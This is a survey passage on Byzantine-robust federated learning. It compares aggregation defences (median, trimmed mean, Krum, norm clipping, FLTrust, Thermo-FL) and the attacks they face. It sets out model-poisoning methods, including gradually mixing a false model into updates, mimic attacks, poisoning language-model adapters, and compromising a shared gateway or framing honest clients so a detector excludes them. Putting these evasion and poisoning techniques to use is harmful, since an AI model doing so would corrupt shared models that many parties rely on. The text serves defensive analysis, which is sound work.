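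*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) provides another example, a secure aggregation protocol in which groups of devices vote on whether each model parameter should go up or down. To keep its vote private, each device splits it into shares and distributes them among the group. An edge server then reconstructs only the majority result from what the devices send it. The protocol treats a share as Byzantine if it is inconsistent with honest execution for any reason, such as a compromised device, a firmware bug or a memory fault. Joo and colleagues call the recovery "intent-agnostic" because it handles faulty and manipulated shares identically.

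The edge server recovers the correct result if

2e + s ≤ n − 2t − 1

where e is the number of wrong shares, s the number of missing ones, n the number of active devices, and t the number of devices that could pool their information with the edge server without exposing the others' votes. With ten devices and t = 2, the right-hand side is 5. The group can cope with five missing shares but only two wrong ones. A wrong share costs twice as much because the server has to find it as well as do without it.

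The formula quantifies the benefit that Lamport and colleagues attributed to signatures. If the server can recognise and discard an altered share, the share counts as missing instead of wrong, and the same group could tolerate five altered messages instead of two. This follows from the formula, but Joo and colleagues didn't test it.

The protocol works the same way whatever an attacker's intent, but it depends partly on the route of the attack. It assumes authenticated channels between devices when they exchange shares, and between the edge servers, so messages can't be altered there undetected. The recovery step corrects wrong shares, but it can't correct a dishonest vote that a device has shared correctly. The main protection against such a device is that it has only one vote.

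### Mixing a false model into honest updates

Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023), in *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, describe an attack that starts out looking honest and gradually becomes more harmful. Their attacker is an insider who controls one or more clients. At round t, the attacker sends

W_sent(t) = g(t) · W_honest(t) + (1 − g(t)) · W_false

W_honest is what the client would have sent after proper training, and W_false is a model that the attacker has trained in advance. The weight on W_honest, g(t), starts at 1 and falls towards 0. In the experiments, g(t) = 1 / √(t + 1), so W_honest makes up 100% of the message at round 0, 50% at round 3, 20% at round 24 and 10% at round 99. An attacker who wants to wait can keep g at 1 for longer.

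The attack doesn't need the boosting used in model replacement, because the attacker takes part in every round. Suppose N clients have equal weight and would all send roughly the same honest parameters v. The average then becomes

v + ((1 − g) / N) · (W_false − v)

With 20 clients and g close to 0, each round moves the global model about 5% of the way towards the false one. The honest clients pull it back, but perhaps not far enough. For example, a model might have one parameter, for which the honest clients' data favour 0 and the false model has 1. If honest training removes 10% of the error in each round, the parameter settles at about 0.34. If it removes only 1%, the parameter settles at about 0.84. These figures come from the averaging rule, not from the paper's experiments, but they suggest that one client could eventually outweigh 19 others if honest training progresses slowly, because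 the attacker pulls the model towards the false one in every round.

To find the attacker, the aggregator looks at how much each client's parameters have changed since its previous message. It proceeds as follows.

1. For client j, it calculates the change ΔWⱼ(t) = Wⱼ(t) − Wⱼ(t − 1).
2. For each parameter, it takes the median of the other clients' changes.
3. It finds the parameter on which client j differs most from this median. The size of that difference is the client's score for the round.
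4. It averages the scores over an interval of several rounds and flags the client if the average exceeds a threshold.
5. It ignores a client's updates during the next interval if it has flagged the client in more than half of all intervals so far. It keeps scoring the client, and readmits it once the share of flags drops below half.

Comparing each client's change with the median of the other clients' changes keeps the attacker from making honest clients look suspicious. Suppose four honest clients change a parameter by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the attacker changes it by 0.60. The median of the four honest changes is 0.105, so the attacker's difference is 0.495. For the client with 0.12, the median of the other four changes is also 0.105, so its difference is only 0.015. If the aggregator used the mean, the attacker would raise that client's comparison value to 0.225 and its difference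 to 0.105.

The majority vote over intervals corrects occasional mistakes. If the aggregator flags an attacker in 70% of intervals and an honest client in 20%, the shares of flags will settle near those values, on opposite sides of one half. Shalom and colleagues state that, with probability one, the aggregator will eventually and permanently ignore all attackers and include all honest clients. This requires more than half of the clients to be honest. Their data must also be drawn independently from the same distribution and have few extreme values (technically, be sub-Gaussian). The paper sketches the argument for the majority vote and leaves the detailed proofs to a longer version.

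The assumption about the data is strong. If a hospital treats unusual patients, its honest updates may differ from the median as much as an attacker's. Shalom and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that many theoretical papers make the same assumption.

The vote also depends on the attack remaining visible. Between rounds 0 and 1, g falls from 1 to 0.71, which moves the attacker's message 29% of the way towards the false model. Between rounds 24 and 25, the shift is only 0.4 percentage points. If the false model stays fixed, the attacker's messages hardly change once g is close to 0, and the score depends mostly on how much the honest clients are still changing. If the aggregator flagged a client in the first ten intervals and never again, it would readmit the client after about twenty intervals. The guarantee excludes this by requiring that the aggregator be more likely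 than not to detect an attacker in each interval.

Shalom and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 5, 10 and 20 clients, one of which was malicious each time. They divided 60,000 training images randomly and equally among the clients, giving each 12,000, 6,000 or 3,000, and tested the resulting models on another 10,000 images. Each interval lasted five rounds, and they repeated the experiments 100 times with different random divisions of the data.

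In one attack, the false model classified every picture as a 9. Without the detector, more honest clients slowed the attack, but it still succeeded against 19 of them. With the detector, the aggregator found the attacker before the attack could affect the model, which then converged normally. In the other attack, the false model swapped all the labels in a fixed way, so that a 0 was labeled 3 and a 9 was labeled 1, for example. The detector also protected the model from this attack.

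These results support the method under conditions close to its assumptions. The random division gave all clients similar data, and the single attacker made up 5% to 20% of the clients, far below the limit of one half. Shalom and colleagues measured the error of the finished model, not how often the detector flagged each client, so the tests don't show how many honest clients it excluded.

Although the paper describes only insiders, the attack formula suits an outsider at least as well. An insider has to train on real data in every round to calculate W_honest. An outsider who can read and replace a client's messages gets W_honest from the client, which has already done the training, and only has to mix in the false model. Both attackers need to prepare the false model in advance, which takes suitable data and knowledge of the model's structure. The detector gives the same W_sent the same score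 whichever attacker sends it.

An outsider who can add to a client's message but not read it can approximate this attack. The formula is equivalent to adding (1 − g) · (W_false − W_honest) to the message. The outsider doesn't know W_honest, but could substitute the current global model if they have a copy. The two are probably similar late in training, so the error would be small.

The two routes could lead to different results under the majority vote, which works best if the same clients remain malicious, as an insider's do. Suppose an outsider can reach ten clients and alters the messages of a different one in each interval. The aggregator may notice every alteration, but it flags each client in only about a tenth of the intervals. No client's share of flagged intervals stays above one half for long, so the aggregator keeps accepting altered updates. An insider with a single device couldn't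 do this, though one with ten devices could. To protect against both routes, the vote's guarantee would have to hold even when the set of false updates changes over time.

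## Defences that examine only the updates received

An aggregator that examines only the values of the updates can be used without knowing the route of an attack. Norm clipping, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum all work this way, but they tolerate different numbers of false updates and rest on different assumptions about the honest ones. In their basic forms, they need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. As before, the aggregator receives n updates y₁, …, yₙ, and at most f of them are false.

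### Norm clipping

Norm clipping limits the length, or norm, of each update. The aggregator chooses a limit M, shrinks any longer update to length M without changing its direction, and then averages:

A(y₁, …, yₙ) = (1 / n) · Σᵢ yᵢ / max(1, ‖yᵢ‖ / M)

If updates are clipped to a maximum length of M = 3, an update of length 30 shrinks to a tenth of its size. Two clipped vectors can differ by at most 2M, so f false updates among n can shift the average by at most 2fM / n. There is no threshold of f at which the attacker suddenly gains control. But clipping never removes a false update completely, and an attacker who takes part in every round can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

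Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows M, the limit on an update's norm, and trains a backdoor whose updates stay within it. In their handwriting experiment, with one attacker in every round, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. Setting M to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. Setting M to 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model then helped. They give no general method for choosing M or the amount of noise.

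### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. If [y]ⱼ is the j-th number in an update, the result for parameter j is

[A]ⱼ = median([y₁]ⱼ, …, [yₙ]ⱼ)

The trimmed mean sorts the n values for each parameter, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest:

[A]ⱼ = (1 / (n − 2k)) · (sum of the values ranked k + 1 to n − k)

For the earlier values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −10, dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. If the attacker changes a second value to −10, one false value remains after trimming and the average falls to −2.7. The aggregator therefore has to set k to at least f, whereas computing the median requires no estimate of f.

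Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules cost. Suppose each client has s training examples and the loss has a single, well-defined minimum. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the trimmed mean finds that minimum with an error of

f / (n · √s) + 1 / √(n · s)

The first term is the effect of the false updates, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate. The median adds a term of 1 / s, which matters when clients have few examples, but it tolerates more extreme values in the honest data. In a test with 40 clients, 5% of them training on wrong labels, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

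These proofs assume that all honest clients draw their examples independently from the same distribution. The one for the median also requires, with d parameters,

f / n + √(d · log(…) / (n − f)) + 0.47 · S / √s < 1/2

where S measures how lopsided the gradients are. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters mentioned earlier, the middle term alone exceeds one half unless more than 6.6 million honest clients take part, even if the logarithm is only 1. The median may still work well for neural networks, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

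The number of parameters also matters because an attacker can shift every parameter slightly while staying within the range of honest values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the honest updates, the error of both rules can be √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of parameters. For the same classifier, √d is about 1,290.

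### Krum

The aggregator could select the whole update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, instead of combining parameters one by one. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows how two attackers can defeat this rule. One sends a vector so extreme that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the aggregator selects it.

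Krum, the rule they propose, leaves the most distant updates out of each comparison. It gives each update the score

s(i) = Σ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to yᵢ

and returns the update with the lowest score. With the same five values and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The values of 1.0 score 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −10 scores about 240, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest clients' work.

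Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. It also requires honest updates to be independent estimates of the same gradient, with errors that are small compared with the gradient. For ten clients and two false updates, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical error. Clients can reduce the error by using larger batches, but the gradient shrinks as the model converges, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a different guarantee, which applies to a slightly altered Krum and holds for any f < n/2. Its error bound contains the factor 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f)), which for ten clients rises from 6.75 with one false update to 18 with four.

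| Rule | False updates tolerated | Of 10 | Of 100 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | No fixed limit; shift of at most 2fM / n | – | – | M suits the honest updates |
| Median | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 | Similar data on all clients, limited variance and skew |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ k < n/2 | 4 | 49 | Similar data, few extreme values, a known upper limit on f |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 | 48 | Similar data, small errors relative to the gradient, a known upper limit on f |

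### Why honest clients can look malicious

The assumption that clients have similar data rarely holds in federated learning. These rules can discard or outvote a hospital with unusual patients, or a speaker of a minority language, just as they would an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which honest clients hold either 1 or −1. If six of eleven clients send −1 and five send 1, the average is −0.09, but the median and Krum both return −1, the same value they would return without the other five clients.

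The effect also appears in real training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients. Some digits were much more common than others, and different clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. They say that a classifier with accuracy below 90% here has learned only the two or three most common digits. When they distributed the same kind of data evenly, all three rules scored above 97%.

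An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, the attackers all copy the updates of one honest client. When five of 25 clients did this on balanced digit data divided unevenly among clients, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%. Inspecting the values cannot expose the copies as false, because an honest client produced the originals.

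*Attack of the Tails* (2020) raises a fairness concern about Krum and Multi-Krum, which blocked some backdoor attacks that used unusual pictures but also tended to reject honest clients whose data contained something new to the model.

Better rules can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences between honest clients by two numbers, G and B:

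average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

Here gᵢ is the gradient on honest client i and ḡ is the honest average. G measures disagreement that remains even at the best model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows when the average gradient is steeper. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

When B = 0, this is the usual limit of one half. It falls to a third when B = 1 and to a sixth when B = 2.

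The proof uses two situations in which the aggregator receives the same updates. In both, one group of f clients has data that favour one model, another group of f clients has data that favour a very different model, and the remaining clients have only a weak preference. The attackers are the first group in one situation and the second group in the other. Whatever formula the aggregator uses, the model it chooses will be far from the best one in at least one of the two situations.

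The possible damage grows quickly near the limit. Below it, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to

G² · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

For ten clients and B = 1, this gives 0.5 · G² with two false updates, 3 · G² with three, and no guarantee with four.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the aggregator averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, so honest clients stand out less. However, one false update corrupts its group's average. With four attackers among 20 clients and groups of two, up to four of the ten averages are false, and Krum tolerates only three of ten. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also warns that such steps can lower the share of attackers a rule withstands.

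### A benchmark of 17 defences

Most papers test a defence against a few attacks in a set-up of their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), compared 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. They used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two training methods, one in which clients take a single gradient step per round and one in which they train for longer before reporting. They ran each combination once with data spread evenly among clients and once with an uneven mix of classes, for 2,040 settings in total. All the attackers were clients. Eight attacks manipulate updates to reduce overall accuracy, and the other seven are designed to cause particular wrong answers, mostly through poisoned data.

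The table shows averages over all attacks of each type, both training methods and both ways of dividing the data. Higher accuracy and a lower success rate for targeted attacks are better for the defender.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks (%), MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks (%), MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
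| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bucketing | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST, but it was among the best defences against targeted ones. Norm clipping showed nearly the opposite pattern and hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. This seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues. One likely reason is that they tested boosted updates, while some attacks in the benchmark only train on poisoned images and produce updates of ordinary size, so clipping changes them little.

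FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks, but it uses more than the updates received. The aggregator has a small, clean dataset, trains on it in every round, and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. The proof of Allouah and colleagues, in which the aggregator can't tell which group is honest, therefore doesn't apply to FLTrust. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that stand out most along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips those it keeps and adds noise.

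Uneven data hurt nearly every defence. With single-step training on MNIST, the median's average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell from 91.9% with even data to 52.3% with uneven data, while FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for uneven data, came last against untargeted attacks on both datasets. The benchmark combined it with Krum, so it may have done badly because malicious updates contaminated whole groups.

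In a separate test on MNIST with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24. Accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 false updates out of 50, so the test with 24 attackers exceeded its limit by one.

Some of the most damaging untargeted attacks were the simplest. On CIFAR-10, replacing updates with random noise reduced average accuracy across the defences from 71.2% to 50.3%, and reversing their direction reduced it to 54.2%. An outsider who can read and replace messages could also reverse an update without training a model. The exact ranking of defences is less certain because many have settings that need adjusting for each task. Two failed to run in some CIFAR-10 tests for this reason.

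### Thermo-FL

Shrestha and colleagues designed Thermo-FL, published in August 2026, to adapt language models on small devices that overheat. The devices train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. When a device gets hotter, it trains fewer layers and sends a smaller share of its changes. TERRA, a combination of filters, then protects the aggregation.

The threat model has a separate formula for each route. A malicious client replaces its honest update Δₖ with

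Δₖ′ = 𝒜(Δₖ)

where 𝒜 is any harmful transformation. The simplest is γ · Δₖ with γ < −1, which reverses the update and enlarges it. A man-in-the-middle attacker instead adds a perturbation z in transit:

Δₖ′ = Δₖ + z

If z can be anything, the second formula can produce the same false updates as the first, because the attacker could choose z = 𝒜(Δₖ) − Δₖ. The difference between the routes in the experiments therefore comes from the 𝒜 and z that Shrestha and colleagues chose.

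TERRA processes the updates in four steps, with these settings in the main simulation:

1. **Filter by length.** The aggregator rejects an update if its norm exceeds the median norm by more than 2.5 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the norms from their own median. For norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.3, the median is 1.1 and the deviation 0.1, so the limit is 1.35 and only the last update fails.
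2. **Check the direction.** The aggregator compares each remaining update with a running average of earlier combined updates, using only the parameters that the client sent. It rejects the update if their cosine similarity is below −0.05, meaning that the update points at least slightly backwards.
3. **Clip individual values.** It limits every number to the 80th percentile of the absolute values in the remaining updates.
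4. **Average what arrived.** For each parameter, it averages only over the clients that sent a value, so a missing value doesn't count as zero.

Like the detector of Shalom and colleagues, the second step relies on earlier rounds. It can catch a reversed update of normal size, which the first step would miss. An honest client could fail the same check if its data produce an update that goes against the recent trend.

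#### Simulated attacks from devices

The larger experiment simulated 80 clients, 16 of them malicious, with ten taking part in each of 25 rounds. The clients adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to two tasks, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). The experiment tested two attacks, both from devices. In one, malicious clients multiplied their updates by −3. In the other, they used a mixture of methods, including random noise, model replacement and small changes designed to evade detection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when clients sent only their largest changes.

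| Method | GSM8K, no attack | Reversed | Mixed | BoolQ, no attack | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 32.9 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 32.8 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 69.0 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| Median | 34.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| Krum | 30.4 | 18.6 | 30.6 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| Thermo-FL | 33.7 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |

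Thermo-FL was clearly best on BoolQ. On GSM8K it was about as good as Multi-Krum, which beat it under the reversed attack. Before any training, the model answered 27.4% of the GSM8K problems and 62.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Training with Krum under the reversed attack left it worse at mathematics than it started. Random sampling of clients may have contributed, because Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious clients out of ten. An average round had two, but about 11% of rounds would have had four or more.

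Shrestha and colleagues also added TERRA's steps one at a time. Under the mixed attack on GSM8K, the averaging step alone scored 2.4%. Adding the length filter raised the score to 28.1%, then the direction check raised it to 29.0% and clipping to 31.7%. But without an attack, adding the direction check lowered the score from 32.9% to 27.7%, and clipping then raised it to 33.7%. The direction check may have rejected useful updates, but swings this large also suggest that differences of a few points elsewhere in the results may be unreliable.

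#### Both routes on real devices

The physical test used two Jetson Orin Nano computers as clients and a laptop as the aggregator. They trained a compressed version of the same model on GSM8K for 200 rounds. In the device attack, one client multiplied its updates by −10. To simulate interception, Shrestha and colleagues added Gaussian noise to updates in transit, scaled to each update's standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,319 test problems.

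| Condition | Plain averaging | Thermo-FL without TERRA | Thermo-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.28 | – | 24.64 |
| Device attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.40 |
| Interception | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.65 |

TERRA prevented the complete collapse that both attacks otherwise caused, but it is less clear whether the model still learned anything under attack. An aggregator that rejected every update would also prevent a collapse, by leaving the original model unchanged. The table doesn't give the compressed model's score before training, and the uncompressed model in the simulation started at 27.4%, higher than any result here.

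Two clients are also too few to test most of TERRA's filtering. If one of the two updates is false, there is no honest majority. If the median of two values is defined as their midpoint, as is usual, the length filter can't reject either update. For norms of 1 and 10, the median is 5.5 and the deviation is 4.5, which gives a limit of 16.75. The direction check probably stopped the reversed updates, because it uses earlier rounds instead of a majority. It would be less effective against the simulated interception, because adding random noise as large as the update usually leaves the update pointing partly in the right direction.

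The lower score under interception therefore doesn't show that network attacks are harder to stop than device attacks. The 2.75-point gap amounts to 36 test problems, and the two attacks differed in form and strength. The paper specifies that one client sent reversed updates, but not whether the noise affected one client's messages or both. Random noise is also a poor test of a man-in-the-middle attack, because the attacker could have multiplied a client's update by −10 in transit and produced the same false update as the malicious device.

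## What an attack model loses by ignoring the route

The guarantee for at most f false updates holds whichever route the attacker takes, but it doesn't help an operator choose f. To do that, the operator has to know how one attacker could gain control of many updates at once, which differs between devices and networks.

### How one gateway can exceed the limit

In the example with five clients, the median fails once three values are false. If 0.9 and 1.0 are intact and the other three values are −10, the median is −10. An insider has to compromise three devices to do this. If those three clients send their updates through the same gateway and nothing authenticates the messages, an outsider only has to compromise the gateway.

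An average rate of compromise can hide the danger of a shared gateway. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of 100 devices independently. The expected number of false updates is one, and the chance of 50 or more, enough to defeat the median, is less than one in 10⁷⁰. Now suppose the devices are secure, but 60 of them share a gateway that the attacker has a 1% chance of taking over. The expected number of false updates is only 0.6, yet the median fails in 1% of cases. Devices can also fail together if they all run the same vulnerable app, but a compromised gateway makes joint failure certain for every client behind it.

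Designs for edge networks often include such shared points, for example the regional edge servers in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*. *SecEL* (2020), a design for training among self-driving vehicles, assumes that the vehicles follow the protocol but that the edge node may alter or replace the gradients it collects from them. Every gradient the node handles may therefore be false even though no vehicle is compromised.

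Some defenses can work even when half or more of the clients are malicious. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) requires only one honest client per round, because a trusted server scores every update with its own approximation of the true loss and uses only the best ones. This defense would withstand a compromised gateway that carries updates from three of five clients, but not one that carries all five.

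Shrestha and colleagues attach a similar condition to Thermo-FL. For each parameter, the false updates that get through the filters can contribute at most

(their share of the weight) · q

where q is the limit to which the aggregator clips individual values. With ten equally weighted clients, two false updates can contribute at most 0.2q, and six from behind one gateway can contribute 0.6q. The aggregator also calculates q from the updates it has kept, so an attacker with six of them would influence the limit itself. Shrestha and colleagues say that their filter for oversized updates works only if adversarial clients don't dominate the round's statistics. Their formula for interception describes a change to one update and leaves open how many updates one attacker can reach.

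### Counting devices and links separately

Researchers who study agreement among computers have met the same problem. In *Tolerating Permanent and Transient Value Faults*, Milosevic, Hutle and Schiper agree with Lamport and colleagues that a receiver cannot tell a faulty sender from a faulty link, but point out that it matters which of the two is classified as faulty in a model. If the sender is classified as faulty from then on, one corrupted message from each process makes the whole system count as faulty.

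They therefore distinguish two limits. The static limit caps how many processes have their messages corrupted at any time during the run, and the dynamic limit caps how many corrupted messages each process receives in a single round. If an outsider alters one update per round and works through ten clients in turn, the static count reaches ten, while the dynamic count never exceeds one. The median's guarantee for a single round needs only the dynamic limit, but a defence that judges clients by their history may need the static one. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* assumes that a fixed fraction of the client population is Byzantine, which suits compromised devices better than interception.

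In *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus under Link Failures*, Schmid, Weiss and Keidar limit the number of bad incoming and outgoing links each process may have in a round. A process counts as faulty only if its links exceed those limits. When links fail independently and at random, the probability that these assumptions hold approaches 1 as the system grows, while the corresponding probability for the alternative models they examined approaches 0.

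Schmid and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to federated learning. It allows many links to fail in total, as long as the failures are spread over many receivers. A central aggregator is the only receiver of updates, so every altered upload counts against the same limit. Failures caused by an attacker on a gateway also aren't independent. Both objections are inferences, since they studied agreement among equals.

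Adding a limit for devices to a limit for links may not give the right total. *On the impact of link faults on Byzantine agreement*, which considers systems where both can fail, found that the bounds are not necessarily additive. One reason in federated learning is that a compromised device behind a compromised gateway still sends only one update, so adding the limits can count it twice. The relevant number is how many clients are compromised or sit behind a compromised link. Suppose 20 clients connect through four gateways, five to each, and whoever controls a gateway can alter the updates that pass through it. The median of the 20 updates tolerates nine false ones.

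| What the attacker controls | Components | False updates | Does the median's guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine devices | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| One gateway and four devices behind it | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| One gateway and four devices elsewhere | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Two gateways | 2 | 10 | No |

### What each attacker knows

A guarantee against arbitrary false updates covers even an attacker who knows everything, while an experiment covers only attackers with the knowledge its designer gives them. The stealthy attackers in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* don't coordinate, see other clients' updates or adapt to the defence. An aggregation rule that withstands them may still fail against an interceptor who reads clients' updates before attacking.

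The table compares what different attackers would typically have. "Protected" means encrypted and authenticated.

| Attacker | Global model | Training data | Other clients' updates | Can cause a false update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake client | Yes, when selected | None | At most a past total | Yes |
| Compromised client | Yes, when selected | The device's own | At most a past total | Yes |
| Interceptor of unprotected traffic | Yes, if it passes their position | None | Each one that passes their position | Yes |
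| Observer of protected traffic | No | None | Only who sends, when and how much | No |

A fake client can do damage knowing only the global model, wₜ. In the attack that Mozaffari and colleagues use for this case, the attacker picks a randomly initialised model w′, which performs about as well as guessing, and has every fake client send λ · (w′ − wₜ). A large λ pulls the global model strongly towards w′. An interceptor who can read the global model and replace updates could do the same.

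More careful attacks, such as min-max, start from an estimate of the honest average, and a better estimate makes it easier to judge how far from that average a false update can go. If clients have similar data and the honest values of a parameter have standard deviation σ, the average of k of them typically misses the true average by σ / √k. An insider who knows only one device's update is therefore off by about σ, while an interceptor who reads 25 updates is off by about σ / 5. The insider may be able to calculate the exact total for the previous round, but the interceptor sees updates from the current round.

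But an attacker may not need much knowledge. The attacker in *XFED* defeated five robust aggregation rules and three other defences without seeing honest clients' updates or knowing the aggregation rule. The attack adds a fixed perturbation, scaled by a chosen factor, to an honest update. An outsider's addition to a message in transit has the same form, but an outsider who can't read the message would have to guess the factor, which is critical to the attack's success.

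### A malicious client that also listens

The attacker in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Kai Li and others, combines the insider and outsider positions because it takes part in training and also overhears nearby devices' uploads by radio.

1. The attacker collects the honest models from the current round and the global model from the previous one.
2. They calculate how similar each pair of models is. This gives a graph in which the models are points and the similarities are the strengths of the connections.
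3. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and then reconstructs it, produces an altered version of these connections. The attacker trains it to increase the global model's loss while keeping the malicious model within a set distance of the global one.
4. The attacker separates the features of the honest models from the original connections and recombines them with the altered ones. They upload one of the resulting models as their own.

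The attacker needs no training data, but does need enough time to overhear the other clients, train the autoencoder and upload the result before the round closes.

In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, the attack left the global model's accuracy fluctuating around 82% on MNIST, 81% on FashionMNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10 in experiments with five honest devices. The malicious model was closer to the global model than the honest models were, so an aggregator that rejected the most distant models would have rejected honest clients first. An older attack, which injects a fake device without using overheard models, produced a much more distant model that would have been easier to detect.

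When the number of overheard models rose from 3 to 25, the average accuracy of the clients' models fell by 13.6% on MNIST, 11.2% on FashionMNIST and 16.4% on CIFAR-10. An attack model that counts only false updates can't represent this difference, because the attacker's device sends one false update per round in both cases.

Encryption should remove most of the attacker's advantage. The paper argues that cryptography prevents eavesdropping only "to some extent" and cites published attacks on encrypted connections, including one that exploits the obsolete SSLv2 protocol. The experiments don't test such a break, and the attack needs models it can already read. The experiments also use support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. The paper argues that the same principle applies to neural networks, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

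*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, lets the attacker choose which overheard models to learn from. The attack depends on the same access to readable updates.

### Blaming the wrong client

A robust rule can reject a false update without identifying who falsified it, but some defences also attribute it to the client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) tracks the quality of each client's updates with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of observations. The aggregator then blocks clients that systematically send bad updates. If an outsider is altering a client's messages, blocking that client excludes an honest participant's data from training.

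An outsider could provoke such exclusions deliberately. This is an inference, and the closest published precedent involves an insider. In *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022), clients exchange fragments of their updates before sending the mixed updates to the server. In one strategy, the attacker gives poisoned fragments to honest clients but submits clean updates, to gain reputation and discredit the honest clients. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, this poisons at most a fifth of the mixed updates, half as many as the attacker could poison by also submitting bad updates.

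An outsider on the network wouldn't need the exchange of fragments, because they could conspicuously alter one client's messages until the aggregator blocked that client. If the client was one of the few with data on some class, blocking it would affect the model much as selective dropping does. A permanent block would also last after the attacker had left, while dropping works only as long as they keep interfering. The operator would see a record of a malicious client caught by the defence, so they might not look for a problem in the network.

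Exclusions can also help an insider. Suppose a federation has ten clients, three of them malicious but behaving honestly for now. The median tolerates four false updates out of ten. An outsider working with the insiders alters the updates of four honest clients until the aggregator permanently blocks all four. The three malicious clients then attack. With only six clients left, the median tolerates just two false updates, so the attack can succeed even though no round contained more than four. A per-round guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it takes the number of clients as given.

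Excluding the client protects the model, whoever is to blame, for as long as the outsider alters everything the client sends. The aggregator can't recover the honest value 1.0 from a received −10, so it loses nothing by discarding the message. The harm comes from continuing to exclude the client after the tampering stops.

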